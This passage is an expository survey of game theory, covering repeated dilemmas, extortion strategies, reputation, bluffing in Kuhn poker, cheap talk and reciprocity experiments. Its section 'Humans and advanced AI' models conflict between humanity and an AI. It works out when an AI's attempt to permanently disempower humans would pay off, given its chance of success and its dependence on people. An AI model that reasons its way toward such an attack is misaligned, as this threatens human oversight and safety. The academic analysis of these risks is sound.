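Mistakes are a serious problem for tit-for-tat. When two players use it, one mistaken defection makes them take turns defecting, so each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern. A more generous version sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a paper on learning strategies for such games, reports that this version is more stable than strict tit-for-tat when players make errors, because forgiveness stops the cycle of retaliation.

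A player can forgive at most a third of a very patient opponent's defections and still deter them. A single defection gains the opponent 2 now but loses them 3 in the next round if the player retaliates, so the player must retaliate at least two thirds of the time.

### Price wars that nobody started

So far, each player has seen exactly what the other did. Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped this assumption in 1984, in a model of a cartel whose members agree to limit their output. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so a low price may mean that somebody cheated or only that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they will all produce more for a fixed period and then return to the agreed limits. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but weak demand still sometimes sets off a price war.

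An adapted version of the dilemma shows why the firms fight even though they know that no one has cheated. Suppose the players see only a public report, good or bad, after each round, and the payoffs in the table are averages that they can't observe during play. If both cooperate, the report is bad 10 per cent of the time. If one player cheats, it is bad 60 per cent of the time. The discount factor is 0.9, and after a bad report both players defect for a fixed number of rounds.

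Cheating brings an immediate gain of 2 and makes a punishment more likely by 50 percentage points. With these numbers, three rounds of punishment are slightly too few to deter cheating, and four are enough. The players then cooperate for ten rounds on average before a bad report triggers four rounds of mutual defection. They spend two rounds in seven defecting, although nobody has cheated. If they agreed to overlook bad reports because everyone was honest, cheating would go unpunished and become the better choice.

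Better information can reduce this waste. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a version of the folk theorem for games in which players see only public signals of this kind. Its central condition is roughly that the signals make one player's cheating statistically distinguishable from another's. In the example, a bad report is equally likely whichever player cheats, so the players can't direct the punishment at a suspect and both have to suffer it.

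### Extortion by a player who mostly cooperates

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that exploit a partner in a way that is hard to spot in any single round. They compare long-run average payoffs without discounting. The strategies use only the result of the last round, and Press and Dyson prove that an opponent with a longer memory has no advantage.

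A player's surplus is their payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Player 1 wants a surplus three times as large as Player 2's. After each round, Player 1 subtracts three times Player 2's surplus from their own and divides the result by 26. If Player 1 cooperated in that round, they then add 1. The final number is the probability that Player 1 cooperates in the next round.

| Last round | Player 1's surplus | Player 2's surplus | First surplus minus three times the second | Probability that Player 1 cooperates next |
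|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only Player 1 cooperated** | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only Player 2 cooperated** | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule works because the number added is the expected change in Player 1's rate of cooperation from one round to the next. That rate lies between 0 and 1, so over a long game the changes must average to zero. The fourth column is 26 times those changes, so it averages zero too, and Player 1's average surplus is three times Player 2's whatever Player 2 does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof along these lines. The original proof used determinants, and the wider family is called zero-determinant strategies.

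Player 2's best reply is to cooperate every time. Player 1 then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while Player 2 averages 1.91. If Player 2 always defects instead, both average 1, so Player 2 can hurt the extortioner only by giving up 0.91 per round.

Counting hostile actions would misrepresent this relationship. Player 1 cooperates again after mutual cooperation about 85 per cent of the time. By that count, a Player 2 who resists by always defecting looks much worse than the extortioner. The exploitation comes from the four probabilities together, which ensure that Player 1 takes three quarters of any joint surplus.

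Whether Player 2 is worse off still depends on the baseline. By giving in, Player 2 gets 0.91 more per round than under mutual defection but 1.09 less than under mutual cooperation.

A related strategy fixes Player 2's average payoff. If Player 1 cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the table, Player 2 averages exactly 2 with any strategy, including always cooperating and always defecting.

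### How extortioners fare

Extortion works best against somebody who adapts to it without trying to change it. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who kept making small changes that raised their own score. The extortioner demanded a surplus five times as large as the opponent's, and in every run the opponent ended up cooperating fully. The extortioner then averaged 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. An opponent who recognizes the extortion may instead refuse to cooperate, hoping that the extortioner will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.

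Extortioners do badly in large populations where successful strategies spread, because they increasingly meet each other, and two extortioners hold each other to the payoff from mutual defection. In simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, evolution stopped favouring extortion once the population had more than about ten members. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly, did much better. But extortioners helped cooperation get started, because they could spread by chance among players who always defected, and more cooperative strategies could then replace them. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014), which studies players arranged in a network, compares extortioners to a Trojan horse.

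An extortioner might avoid the problem by recognising other extortioners and sparing them. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage wouldn't last, because opponents would evolve to counteract this recognition.

Extortion lasts longer between two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them, because extortioners don't have to play against their own kind. In one simulation by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, the hosts evolved more slowly than the microbes and ended up with over 90 per cent of the surplus. The microbes kept adapting to the hosts, so a host that stuck to its demands could shape how they evolved. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds that learning agents end up always defecting if they all learn at the same rate, but come close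 to generous tit-for-tat if their rates differ.

People give in to extortion less readily than Press and Dyson's simulated opponent did. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each against an opponent they didn't know was a computer program. Half faced an extortionate strategy and half a generous one, which let them earn at least as much as the program. Both kinds of strategy rewarded cooperation to a similar degree.

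The students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortioners and 67.7 per cent against generous programs. Extortioners earned more than the students they played, but generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than extortioners. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Defecting therefore punished the program at the student's own expense, whereas in the one-shot table defection always benefits the player who chooses it.

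Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had needed more time, or had resented being cheated by what they thought was a person. The researchers repeated the experiment with 256 students and varied the length of the game and what the players knew. The scores below are in the same units as the dilemma's payoff table.

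| Condition | Which program earned more |
|---|---|
| **60 rounds, students unaware of the computer** | Generous |
| **500 rounds, students unaware** | Generous |
| **60 rounds, students aware** | No significant difference |
| **500 rounds, students aware** | Extortionate, 2.94 against 2.26 per round |

In the last condition, students cooperated at similar rates with the extortionate program (68 per cent) and the generous one (65 per cent). People seem willing to accept an unfair deal from a machine if they have long enough to learn that resisting doesn't benefit them, but less willing to accept one from somebody they believe to be a person.

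Human extortioners need some advantage over their partners. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to take more than an equal share, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents per round and their partners earned 16.1 cents, while the other 16 players with this power earned 22.1 cents.

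A partner can also refuse to adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less as it demands a more unequal share. An extortioner that wants the highest payoff will therefore offer an equal split. Win-stay, lose-shift is one of these strategies. So the outcome depends on which player is committed and which adjusts, much as it did when only one bargainer could move first. Someone who sees only a few rounds can't tell which player is committed.

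### Fighting for a reputation

A firm that faces many potential rivals in turn has a reason to fight even if each rival comes only once. In 1978, Reinhard Selten described the difficulty with this idea, which he called the chain-store paradox. In his example, a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and one local firm in each town decides whether to compete. The firms decide one after another, and everyone can see what has happened so far.

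Each of the 20 towns has the payoffs of the entry game, so the chain gets 2 if the local firm stays out, 1 if the firm enters and the chain accommodates it, and −1 if the chain fights. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it accommodates. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't affect the last one, and the chain accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain earns 20 in all. If fighting the first three rivals deterred the rest, the chain would earn −3 + 17 × 2 = 31. Selten accepted the backward reasoning but wrote that in the chain's place he would fight.

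In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how a little doubt resolves the paradox. Suppose the local firms think there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain is the kind that always fights, perhaps because its owner enjoys it. An ordinary chain can then profit by fighting as if it were that kind. A local firm enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half, so if the chain then fights, the probability that it is the fighting kind at least doubles. Six doublings raise that probability from 1 to 64 per cent, which is above one half, so nobody enters after that.

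A chain that always fights will therefore have at most six price wars. In 20 towns, it earns at least −6 + 14 × 2 = 22, slightly more than the 20 it would get by accommodating everyone. In 100 towns, it earns at least 182 instead of 100.

The table for a single town makes each of these price wars look like spite because it leaves out the other towns. Most of the chain's benefit comes from firms in those towns staying out. Each loses the 1 it would have earned by entering, even though the chain does nothing to it. Critics of the American rule on predatory pricing say courts can miss this return.

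The same four economists showed that doubt can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Two selfish players who reason backwards from that round should defect in every round. But if each thinks the other might be committed to something like tit-for-tat, both have a reason to cooperate until near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin found that the result depends heavily on the kind of irrationality the players suspect. A modeller who chooses a suitable kind can get close to any outcome the folk theorem allows in a two-player game, however small the probability of that irrationality. So reputation doesn't supply the missing baseline either, unless there is evidence about what the players suspect.

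### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can't run a game forever, so they use chance to decide whether another round follows. The probability of continuing serves as δ. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared these dilemmas with ones that had a fixed number of rounds. The prospect of further rounds made people significantly less opportunistic, and its effect closely matched the theory's predictions.

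As players gain experience, cooperation rates differ more between games where cooperation can be an equilibrium and games where it can't. Dal Bó and Fréchette had people play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas against changing partners. Where the future mattered too little for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation fell with experience and settled at a low level, as it does in one-shot games. Where it could be an equilibrium, cooperation sometimes took hold, but this required conditions more favorable than the minimum at which the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain it.

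In the dilemma used here, that threshold is 0.5 if each player is sure of the other's plan. If a player instead thinks the other is equally likely to use permanent retaliation or to defect every time, permanent retaliation is worth choosing only if 3 + δ ≥ 6 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.6. At δ = 0.55, two players who are sure of each other's plans could cooperate forever, but a player with this much doubt does better by defecting from the start.

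Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found the same general pattern. People cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that alone doesn't lead most of them to cooperate. So a defection in such a game may show only that the player doubted the other would cooperate.

### Humans and advanced AI

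The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein used a one-shot model to study conflict between humans and advanced AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Humanity and a single AI system with different goals each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. The payoffs are 1,000 times those in the prisoner's dilemma used here, with attacking in place of defecting, so attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides.

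Salib and Goldstein propose changing the game by giving AI systems some legal rights, including the rights to make contracts and own property. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, and either side would lose its gains from future trades if it started a war. As in other repeated games, the injured party can respond to a minor breach, such as failing to deliver what a contract promised, by ending trade. This threat works if future trade is valuable enough.

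An attack that succeeds completely is different, because it leaves nobody to retaliate. Suppose peace gives each side 3 per year. A successful attacker gets g per year forever, and a failed attack leads to permanent war at 1 per year. If the attack succeeds with probability q, it is worth making when

(qg + 1 − q)/(1 − δ) > 3/(1 − δ).

The discount factor cancels out, so patience doesn't prevent attacks. If g is 5, an attack is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above one half. Trade can still keep the peace if it makes the other side worth more as a partner than as a victim. If an AI system relied on people to run its power stations and repair its hardware, g might be only 2, and even an attack certain to succeed would leave the system worse off. If it later learned to manage without them, g could rise above 3, which could make an attack worthwhile.

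The possibility of a decisive attack also weakens cooperation on smaller matters. The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, so a δ of 0.6 is enough. But a 20 per cent chance that the other side will end the relationship before the next round lowers the effective discount factor to 0.48, which is too low to sustain cooperation.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that simple games like the prisoner's dilemma are a poor model of many conflicts, because the parties can negotiate over long periods, monitor each other to some extent and know things that the other side doesn't. In one of his examples, two countries dispute a territory that they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each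 country's payoff by 2. Each can then expect a payoff of 3 from war, or 5 if they let a trusted simulation of the war decide who gets the territory.

The loser would have to commit to accepting the result, and the winner to demanding no more than it gives them. Clifton considers the difficulty of making such commitments one of the two most plausible reasons why rational parties fight, the other being private information. The difficulty is greatest when the balance of power is shifting. A side that expects to be able to win outright next year can't credibly promise to keep sharing, and an opponent who foresees this has a reason to attack first.

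## Beliefs: bluffing, deception and judged intentions

The other reason Clifton gives for wars between rational parties is private information, which the parties can also lie about. A country with a weak army may want its rival to think the army is strong. To change the rival's mind, the country has to do something the rival notices before making its own choice, and a simultaneous game doesn't allow this.

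Players in a simultaneous game can have private information, but they can't use their moves to mislead each other, because that requires someone to observe something and then move later. In the standard model of such games, which John Harsanyi published in the 1960s, each player has a "type" that only that player knows, and everyone knows how likely each type is. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, for example, each bidder knows what the painting is worth to them and has a rough idea of how the others will bid. Nobody sees another bidder's offer until all the offers are in, so it can't change what they believe when they bid. In an open auction, a low opening bid might persuade a rival that the painting is a copy.

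### Bluffing in three-card poker

In 1950, Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 chip in the pot and get one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 can bet 1 more chip or check (bet nothing). After a bet, Player 2 can call by matching it or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. After a check, Player 2 can also check or can bet 1 chip. If Player 2 bets, Player 1 must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

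A jack can win only if the other player folds, so betting with it is a bluff. The equilibrium strategies are below, where b can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | Player 1 bets at once | Player 1 calls after checking | Player 2 calls a bet | Player 2 bets after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | b | never | never | 1/3 |
| **Queen** | never | b + 1/3 | 1/3 | never |
| **King** | 3b | always | always | always |

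Suppose Player 2 has the queen and sees a bet. Player 1 was equally likely to get the jack or the king, but bets the king three times as often as the jack, so the chance that Player 1 has the king is 3/4. Calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −1. Folding also gives −1, so Player 2 is willing to call one time in three.

At that calling rate, bluffing with the jack is as good for Player 1 as checking, which loses 1. The bluff loses 2 against the king. Against the queen, it loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise, which averages zero. The bluff therefore also loses 1 on average.

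On average, Player 1 loses 1 with the jack and 1/3 with the queen, and wins 7/6 with the king. The three cards are equally likely, so the value of the game to Player 1 is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18. Moving first is a disadvantage here because Player 2 sees an action before choosing.

When Player 1 bluffs with the jack against the queen, Player 2's estimate of the chance of a king rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although Player 1 doesn't have it. The bluff misleads Player 2 about that deal but not about Player 1's strategy. Over many deals, a quarter of the bets that Player 2 sees while holding the queen come from a jack, as Player 2 expects.

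The bluff would exploit Player 2 if Player 2 were wrong about Player 1's strategy. If Player 2 thinks that Player 1 never bets a jack, Player 2 folds every queen. Player 1 can then bet every jack and lose only 1/2 on average. If Player 2 knows that Player 1 always bets both the jack and the king, a bet is equally likely to mean either card. Calling with the queen then averages 0, so Player 2 always calls and every bluff loses 2. The same bet with the same card can therefore gain, break even or lose, depending on what Player 2 believes about Player 1's other bets.

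Checking can mislead too. In the equilibrium where b is 0, Player 1 never bets first, even with the king. Player 2 sometimes bluffs with the jack after the check and loses 2 if Player 1 has the king. A list of deceptive actions that included bets but not checks would therefore be incomplete.

A table of complete strategies can represent all of this, with 27 strategies for Player 1 and 64 for Player 2 once equivalent ones are merged. Each cell, however, gives the average payoff over the six possible deals, so it shows whether a strategy that includes bluffing does well but doesn't show any particular bluff. The formal definition of defection doesn't help either, because it rules out defection in zero-sum games such as poker.

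### Messages that cost nothing

A bluff in poker puts money at risk, but talk is often free. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed free talk in a model where an informed person sends a message to another person, who then has to act.

Suppose a house needs repairs costing between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and only a surveyor knows the cost. The owner wants to spend exactly what the house needs. The surveyor is more cautious and wants the owner to spend 0.1 more. Each loses the square of the difference between what the owner spends and what that person wants spent.

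If the owner believed every figure, the surveyor would add 0.1 to the true one. An owner who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the surveyor would then add 0.2. So exact figures can't be reliable in equilibrium, but a vaguer report can. In the most informative equilibrium, the surveyor says only whether the repairs are minor (below 0.3) or major, and the owner spends 0.15 or 0.65. When the house needs exactly 0.3, the surveyor wants the owner to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those two amounts, so the surveyor is indifferent between the two reports. The surveyor prefers to say "minor" when the house needs less than 0.3 and "major" when it needs more.

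The surveyor's report cuts the owner's average loss by 63 per cent compared with no report, and the surveyor gains as much as the owner. If the surveyor wanted the owner to overspend by 0.25 or more, no message would be informative. There is also always an equilibrium in which the owner ignores the surveyor.

Nobody in these equilibria believes anything false about how the surveyor reports. For an example of an actual lie, suppose the owner believes every figure and the surveyor adds 0.1 to the true value. The surveyor's loss falls from 0.01 to 0, and the owner's rises from 0 to 0.01. If both losses are weighted equally, their total doesn't change, so the lie isn't a formal defection. A smaller lie of 0.05 reduces the total loss from 0.01 to 0.005. Anyone who thinks these lies violate the owner's right to the truth will need a test other than formal defection.

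### Spoofing and filtering

David Manheim, who has catalogued ways several learning systems can go wrong together, describes two methods of attacking a victim through the data it learns from. In spoofing, the attacker plants false evidence. For example, some traders illegally post orders they intend to cancel, so that others see demand that isn't there. In filtering, the attacker hides true evidence so that what remains is misleading. Manheim points out that filtering can work even where nobody can fabricate data.

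Suppose 60 of a restaurant's last 100 customers were happy and 40 were not, and all 100 would normally post reviews. If the owner adds 100 fake good reviews, 160 of the 200 reviews are good, or 80 per cent. If the owner instead persuades 30 of the unhappy customers not to post, 60 of the 70 reviews are good, or 86 per cent. Filtering out bad reviews misleads readers more than adding fake ones in this case, although every review posted is honest.

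A diner who knew about the 30 missing reviews could work back to the true figure of 60 per cent. The harm depends on the diner being wrong about how the reviews arose. Player 2 makes no such mistake in equilibrium poker, because Player 2 knows how often Player 1 bluffs. A strategy could therefore count as deceptive if it works only because the other player has the wrong model of it.

This test clears a fraudster whom nobody believes, so it needs a separate rule for attempts. It may also blame an honest person whose behaviour someone else misreads. Faulty models can do damage without any attacker. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

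### Kindness after each move

Beliefs also affect how players judge what others have already done to them. Rabin's kindness function depends on what a player believes the other is doing, but it applies to the normal form, where nobody learns anything during play. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) illustrates the problem with the sequential prisoner's dilemma, where Player 2 sees Player 1's move before choosing.

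If the material stakes are small enough, Rabin's theory allows an equilibrium in which Player 1 cooperates and Player 2 plans to cooperate whatever Player 1 does. Planning to cooperate even after a defection makes little sense for a Player 2 who cares about reciprocity. The theory allows it because Player 1 doesn't defect, so Player 2 never has to carry out that part of the plan, just as the incumbent in the entry game never has to carry out its empty threat.

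Subgame perfection alone doesn't solve the problem, because Player 2 might still want to cooperate after a defection if Player 2 still believed that Player 1 was kind. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore make players update their beliefs at every history. They also assume that players treat each move as deliberate, so Player 2 doesn't interpret a defection as a mistake.

At each history, player i's utility is

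Uᵢ = πᵢ + Yᵢκᵢλᵢ.

Here πᵢ is i's material payoff, such as money, κᵢ is i's kindness to the other player, λᵢ is how kind i thinks the other player is being, and Yᵢ measures how much i cares about reciprocity. Kindness is again the payoff one player expects to give the other minus the equitable payoff, but it is not divided by the range, as it is in Rabin's model.

The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and p is the probability that Player 2 cooperates after Player 1 does. If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 expects 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p. If Player 1 defects, Player 2 defects too and gets 1. The equitable payoff is halfway between these two payoffs, at 3 − p, so cooperating has a kindness of 2 − p and defecting has a kindness of −(2 − p).

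Player 1 gives more by cooperating when expecting Player 2 to take advantage of it than when expecting cooperation in return, so the cooperation is kinder in the first case (2) than in the second (1).

If Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 can gain 2 by defecting, which reduces Player 1's payoff by 3. Player 2 is willing to cooperate if 3Y₂(2 − p) is at least 2. Player 2 always cooperates when Y₂ is above 2/3, never does when it is below 1/3, and cooperates with probability p = 2 − 2/(3Y₂) in between. If Player 1 defects, Player 2 defects whatever the value of Y₂.

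With Y₂ at 1, Player 2's reasons for defecting look like this:

| Player 1's move | Its kindness | Material gain from defecting | Reciprocity gain from defecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | +1 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| **Defected** | −1 | +1 | +4 | +5 |

Self-defence counts as unkind in the theory. Defecting against a defector has a kindness of −2, compared with −1.5 for defecting against a cooperator. Exploitation and self-defence differ in λ, which is how Player 2 sees the move Player 1 has just made. In the two-by-two table, Player 2 has no earlier move to judge.

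People who care about reciprocity can still get stuck in a conflict. Suppose Player 2 would copy either move, but Player 1 thinks that Player 2 expects a defection. Player 1 then believes that Player 2 plans to give Player 1 only 1 when 5 was possible, a kindness of −2. Cooperating would raise both players' material payoffs from 1 to 3. But if Y₁ is above 0.5, Player 1 would rather hurt Player 2 than take the extra 2, and defects. Player 2 sees this as unkind and defects in return, so both beliefs turn out to be right. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger describe such outcomes as self-fulfilling expectations.

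One version of the game "So Long, Sucker" shows that people may resent even an unavoidable harm. Player 1 must choose which of two other players gets nothing. That person then decides which of the remaining two gets 3 and which gets 1. Player 1 can't avoid hurting somebody, but the victim considers the choice unkind because they could have got 3 if Player 1 had picked the other person. A victim who cares enough about reciprocity will give Player 1 the 1, even if this punishment lowers the victim's own payoff slightly.

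### The offer the proposer didn't make

In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to deny the proposer 8. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested whether the response to an offer depends on what else the proposer could have offered.

In small versions of the ultimatum game, the proposer had very few options. One was always 8/2, which gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, report that responders rejected this offer 44 per cent of the time when the proposer's alternative was 5/5, but only 27 per cent when it was 2/8. The responder chose between the same two outcomes in both games, so a theory based only on final payoffs can't explain the difference.

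The two kindness measures also fit this result poorly. If the proposer expects the responder to accept either offer, Rabin's measure gives 8/2 a score of −1/2 in both games. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure, which doesn't divide by the range, gives it −1.5 when the alternative was 5/5 and −3 when it was 2/8. It therefore rates 8/2 as more unkind in the game where responders accepted it more often. Neither measure accounts for how much the proposer would have had to give up to make the other offer.

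Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that somebody was dividing 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate the kindness of each division from −100 to +100. The average rating of an 8/2 division varied a great deal with the other divisions that the person could have chosen.

| What else the other person could have offered | Rating of 8/2 |
|---|---|
| **Every other whole-franc split** | −71.9 |
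| **5/5 or 2/8** | −70.6 |
| **Only 2/8** | −47.7 |
| **Nothing else** | −31.5 |
| **Only less generous splits** | −9.1 |

These are answers to hypothetical questions, but they fit the rejection rates. People don't seem to blame somebody much for refusing to take the small share themselves, but they blame them far more for passing up an equal split.

Falk and Fischbacher built a theory on this pattern. It measures kindness or unkindness by the difference between the two players' payoffs, then reduces that measure if the other player had no reasonable alternative. The size of this reduction varies between people, and some respond to unequal outcomes even when nobody intended them. When Sally Blount had a random device choose the offers, responders accepted low ones much more often, but a few still rejected very unequal ones. So responders may reject an offer because they dislike the outcome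 as well as because they are angry at the proposer.

### The same game as a tree and as a matrix

If people judge intentions from earlier moves, they may behave differently when a game's presentation makes those moves harder to see. Kevin McCabe, Vernon Smith and Michael LePore compared how people played the same game as a tree and as a matrix. People tried to cooperate more often in the tree version, and in some treatments they also succeeded more often.

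The researchers reasoned that cooperation in these games requires reciprocity, which is harder to achieve when a player can't detect the other's intentions. The second player can see in the tree that the first has taken a risk, but has to imagine it in the matrix. Earlier experiments by Andrew Schotter and colleagues and by Amnon Rapoport also found consistent differences between the two forms.

Other evidence suggests that presentation often makes little difference. Many experimenters ask responders to write down in advance how they would answer each possible move, so that they choose a complete strategy. In 2011, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed 29 comparisons between this method and ordinary play, in which responders see the actual move first. Sixteen comparisons found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. The differences tended to involve punishment,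 with people punishing less when they decided in advance.

The two sets of findings may be compatible, because a question such as "What will you do if the other player cooperates?" reminds the responder of the earlier move, while a grid of numbers doesn't. If so, von Neumann and Morgenstern were often right that people can plan their responses in advance, but a matrix may be a poor way to ask for the plan. The difference in punishment also matters for judging hostility, because retaliation is one of the acts a modeller most needs to predict.

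### Measuring what players believed

Most experiments on reciprocity record what people do without measuring their beliefs. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, measured both. In Antwerp, 132 students each played a sequential prisoner's dilemma once, in pairs. Two cooperators got €6 each, two defectors got €2 each, and a lone defector got €8 while the cooperator got nothing. Before playing, the students estimated how others would behave and what others expected, and got €3 for each estimate within five percentage points of the truth.

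| Situation | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| **First movers** | 27 of 66 |
| **Second movers after cooperation** | 10 of 27 |
| **Second movers after defection** | 0 of 39 |

With these payoffs, cooperating cost the second mover €2 and gave the first mover €6 whether the first mover had cooperated or defected, so second movers' choices in the two situations can be compared directly. If the second movers who returned cooperation had simply been generous, some people should also have cooperated after a defection, but nobody did.

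A dislike of inequality could also produce this pattern. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can make the payoffs equal, at €6 each, by cooperating too. If the first mover defects, cooperating would leave the first mover with €8 and the second mover with nothing. The experiment can't separate this motive from a judgement about intentions. The ultimatum games separate the two better, because the 8/2 split is just as unequal in both games.

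The researchers then used each player's stated beliefs to check whether the player's choice gave a higher material payoff or a higher reciprocity payoff than the alternative. If it gave neither, the sequential theory couldn't explain it, however much the player cared about reciprocity. Of the 66 first movers, 52 passed this test. Twelve of the other 14 cooperated when both motives favoured defecting. They expected little cooperation in return, so they may have cooperated out of hope or to avoid guilt.

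All the second movers passed, but the test was easy for them. If the first mover cooperates, either choice passes, because defecting gives more money and cooperating gives a higher reciprocity payoff. If the first mover defects, both motives favour defecting, so the result doesn't show whether the second movers were angry or just selfish.

The researchers also ran an ultimatum game with 172 students in Leuven, in which the proposer offered either 5/5 or 7/3. Responders accepted all 40 equal offers and rejected 4 of the 44 unequal ones. Proposers had expected them to reject 34 per cent of the unequal offers, so some who offered 5/5 may have been trying to avoid retaliation that was much less likely than they thought. About four fifths of proposers again passed the test, and all who failed had made the equal offer.

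Dhaene and Bouckaert also compared average behaviour and beliefs with the theory's equilibrium. The match was poor in the ultimatum game but good in the prisoner's dilemma, except for beliefs about how often people defect after a defection. The payment scheme may have biased those beliefs. Overall, the theory seems to describe second movers better than first movers, some of whom are kinder than it predicts.

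### Which options and beliefs should count

If kindness is judged by comparison with the alternatives, a terrible alternative can make a harmful action look kind. Suppose Player 1 in the dilemma could also destroy everything, leaving both players with −100, and Player 2 would copy either of the ordinary moves. The most Player 1 could give Player 2 is 3 and the least is −100, so the equitable payoff, halfway between them, would be −48.5. Defecting gives Player 2 a payoff of 1, so its kindness would be +49.5.

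Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid this by leaving out wasteful strategies when they calculate the lowest payoff. Roughly, a strategy is wasteful if another one is never worse for either player and is sometimes better for at least one. Rabin also excludes wasteful options, but his test depends on what the player believes will happen next.

Isoni and Sugden found a flaw in the newer rule. Suppose Player 1 can either trust Player 2 or leave both with 0. If Player 1 trusts, Player 2 can return the favour, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or keep the money, which leaves Player 1 with 0.5. Everyone expects Player 2 to return the favour. Under the rule, trusting is kind if Player 2 would get −0.5 by keeping the money. If Player 2 would get 0.5 instead, not trusting is wasteful, because trust would leave both players better off whatever Player 2 did, and so trusting has a kindness of zero.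 But nobody expects Player 2 to keep the money, so it's hard to see why a higher payoff for doing so should make Player 1 less kind.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018), in *Modelling Kindness*, accept the criticism and revise the rule. A strategy now counts as wasteful if another one is never worse for the actor and sometimes better, regardless of how the other player fares. Trusting then has a kindness of zero in both cases, since Player 1 gains by it whatever Player 2 does. They still hold that an act can be kind even if the actor expects to benefit. For example, a firm that pays generous wages may expect harder work in return, but it risks getting none.

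Researchers also disagree about which beliefs people use to judge kindness. Jiang and Wu (2019), in *Belief-updating rule and sequential reciprocity*, argue that people don't always use their most recent beliefs, and propose a rule that updates some beliefs and not others. In the dilemma, suppose Player 1 cooperates, expecting Player 2 to do the same. That cooperation has a kindness of 1. Player 2 defects and later must decide whether to do Player 1 a small favour. If Player 2 judges the cooperation as though Player 1 had known about the defection beforehand, its kindness rises to 2. Player 2 would see Player 1 as more generous only because Player 2 defected. It seems more reasonable to judge Player 1 by what Player 1 expected at the time.

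Updating can also make people disagree with their own earlier plans. Suppose Player 2 can give Player 1 either 4 or 0, and plans to give 4 with probability 3/4. Player 1 expects 3, which is 1 more than the equitable payoff of 2, so Player 2 seems kind. But if Player 1 then gets 0, under the sequential theory Player 1 treats that result as deliberate, and Player 2's kindness falls to −2. Player 1 might have wanted to promise in advance not to retaliate, but will now want to.

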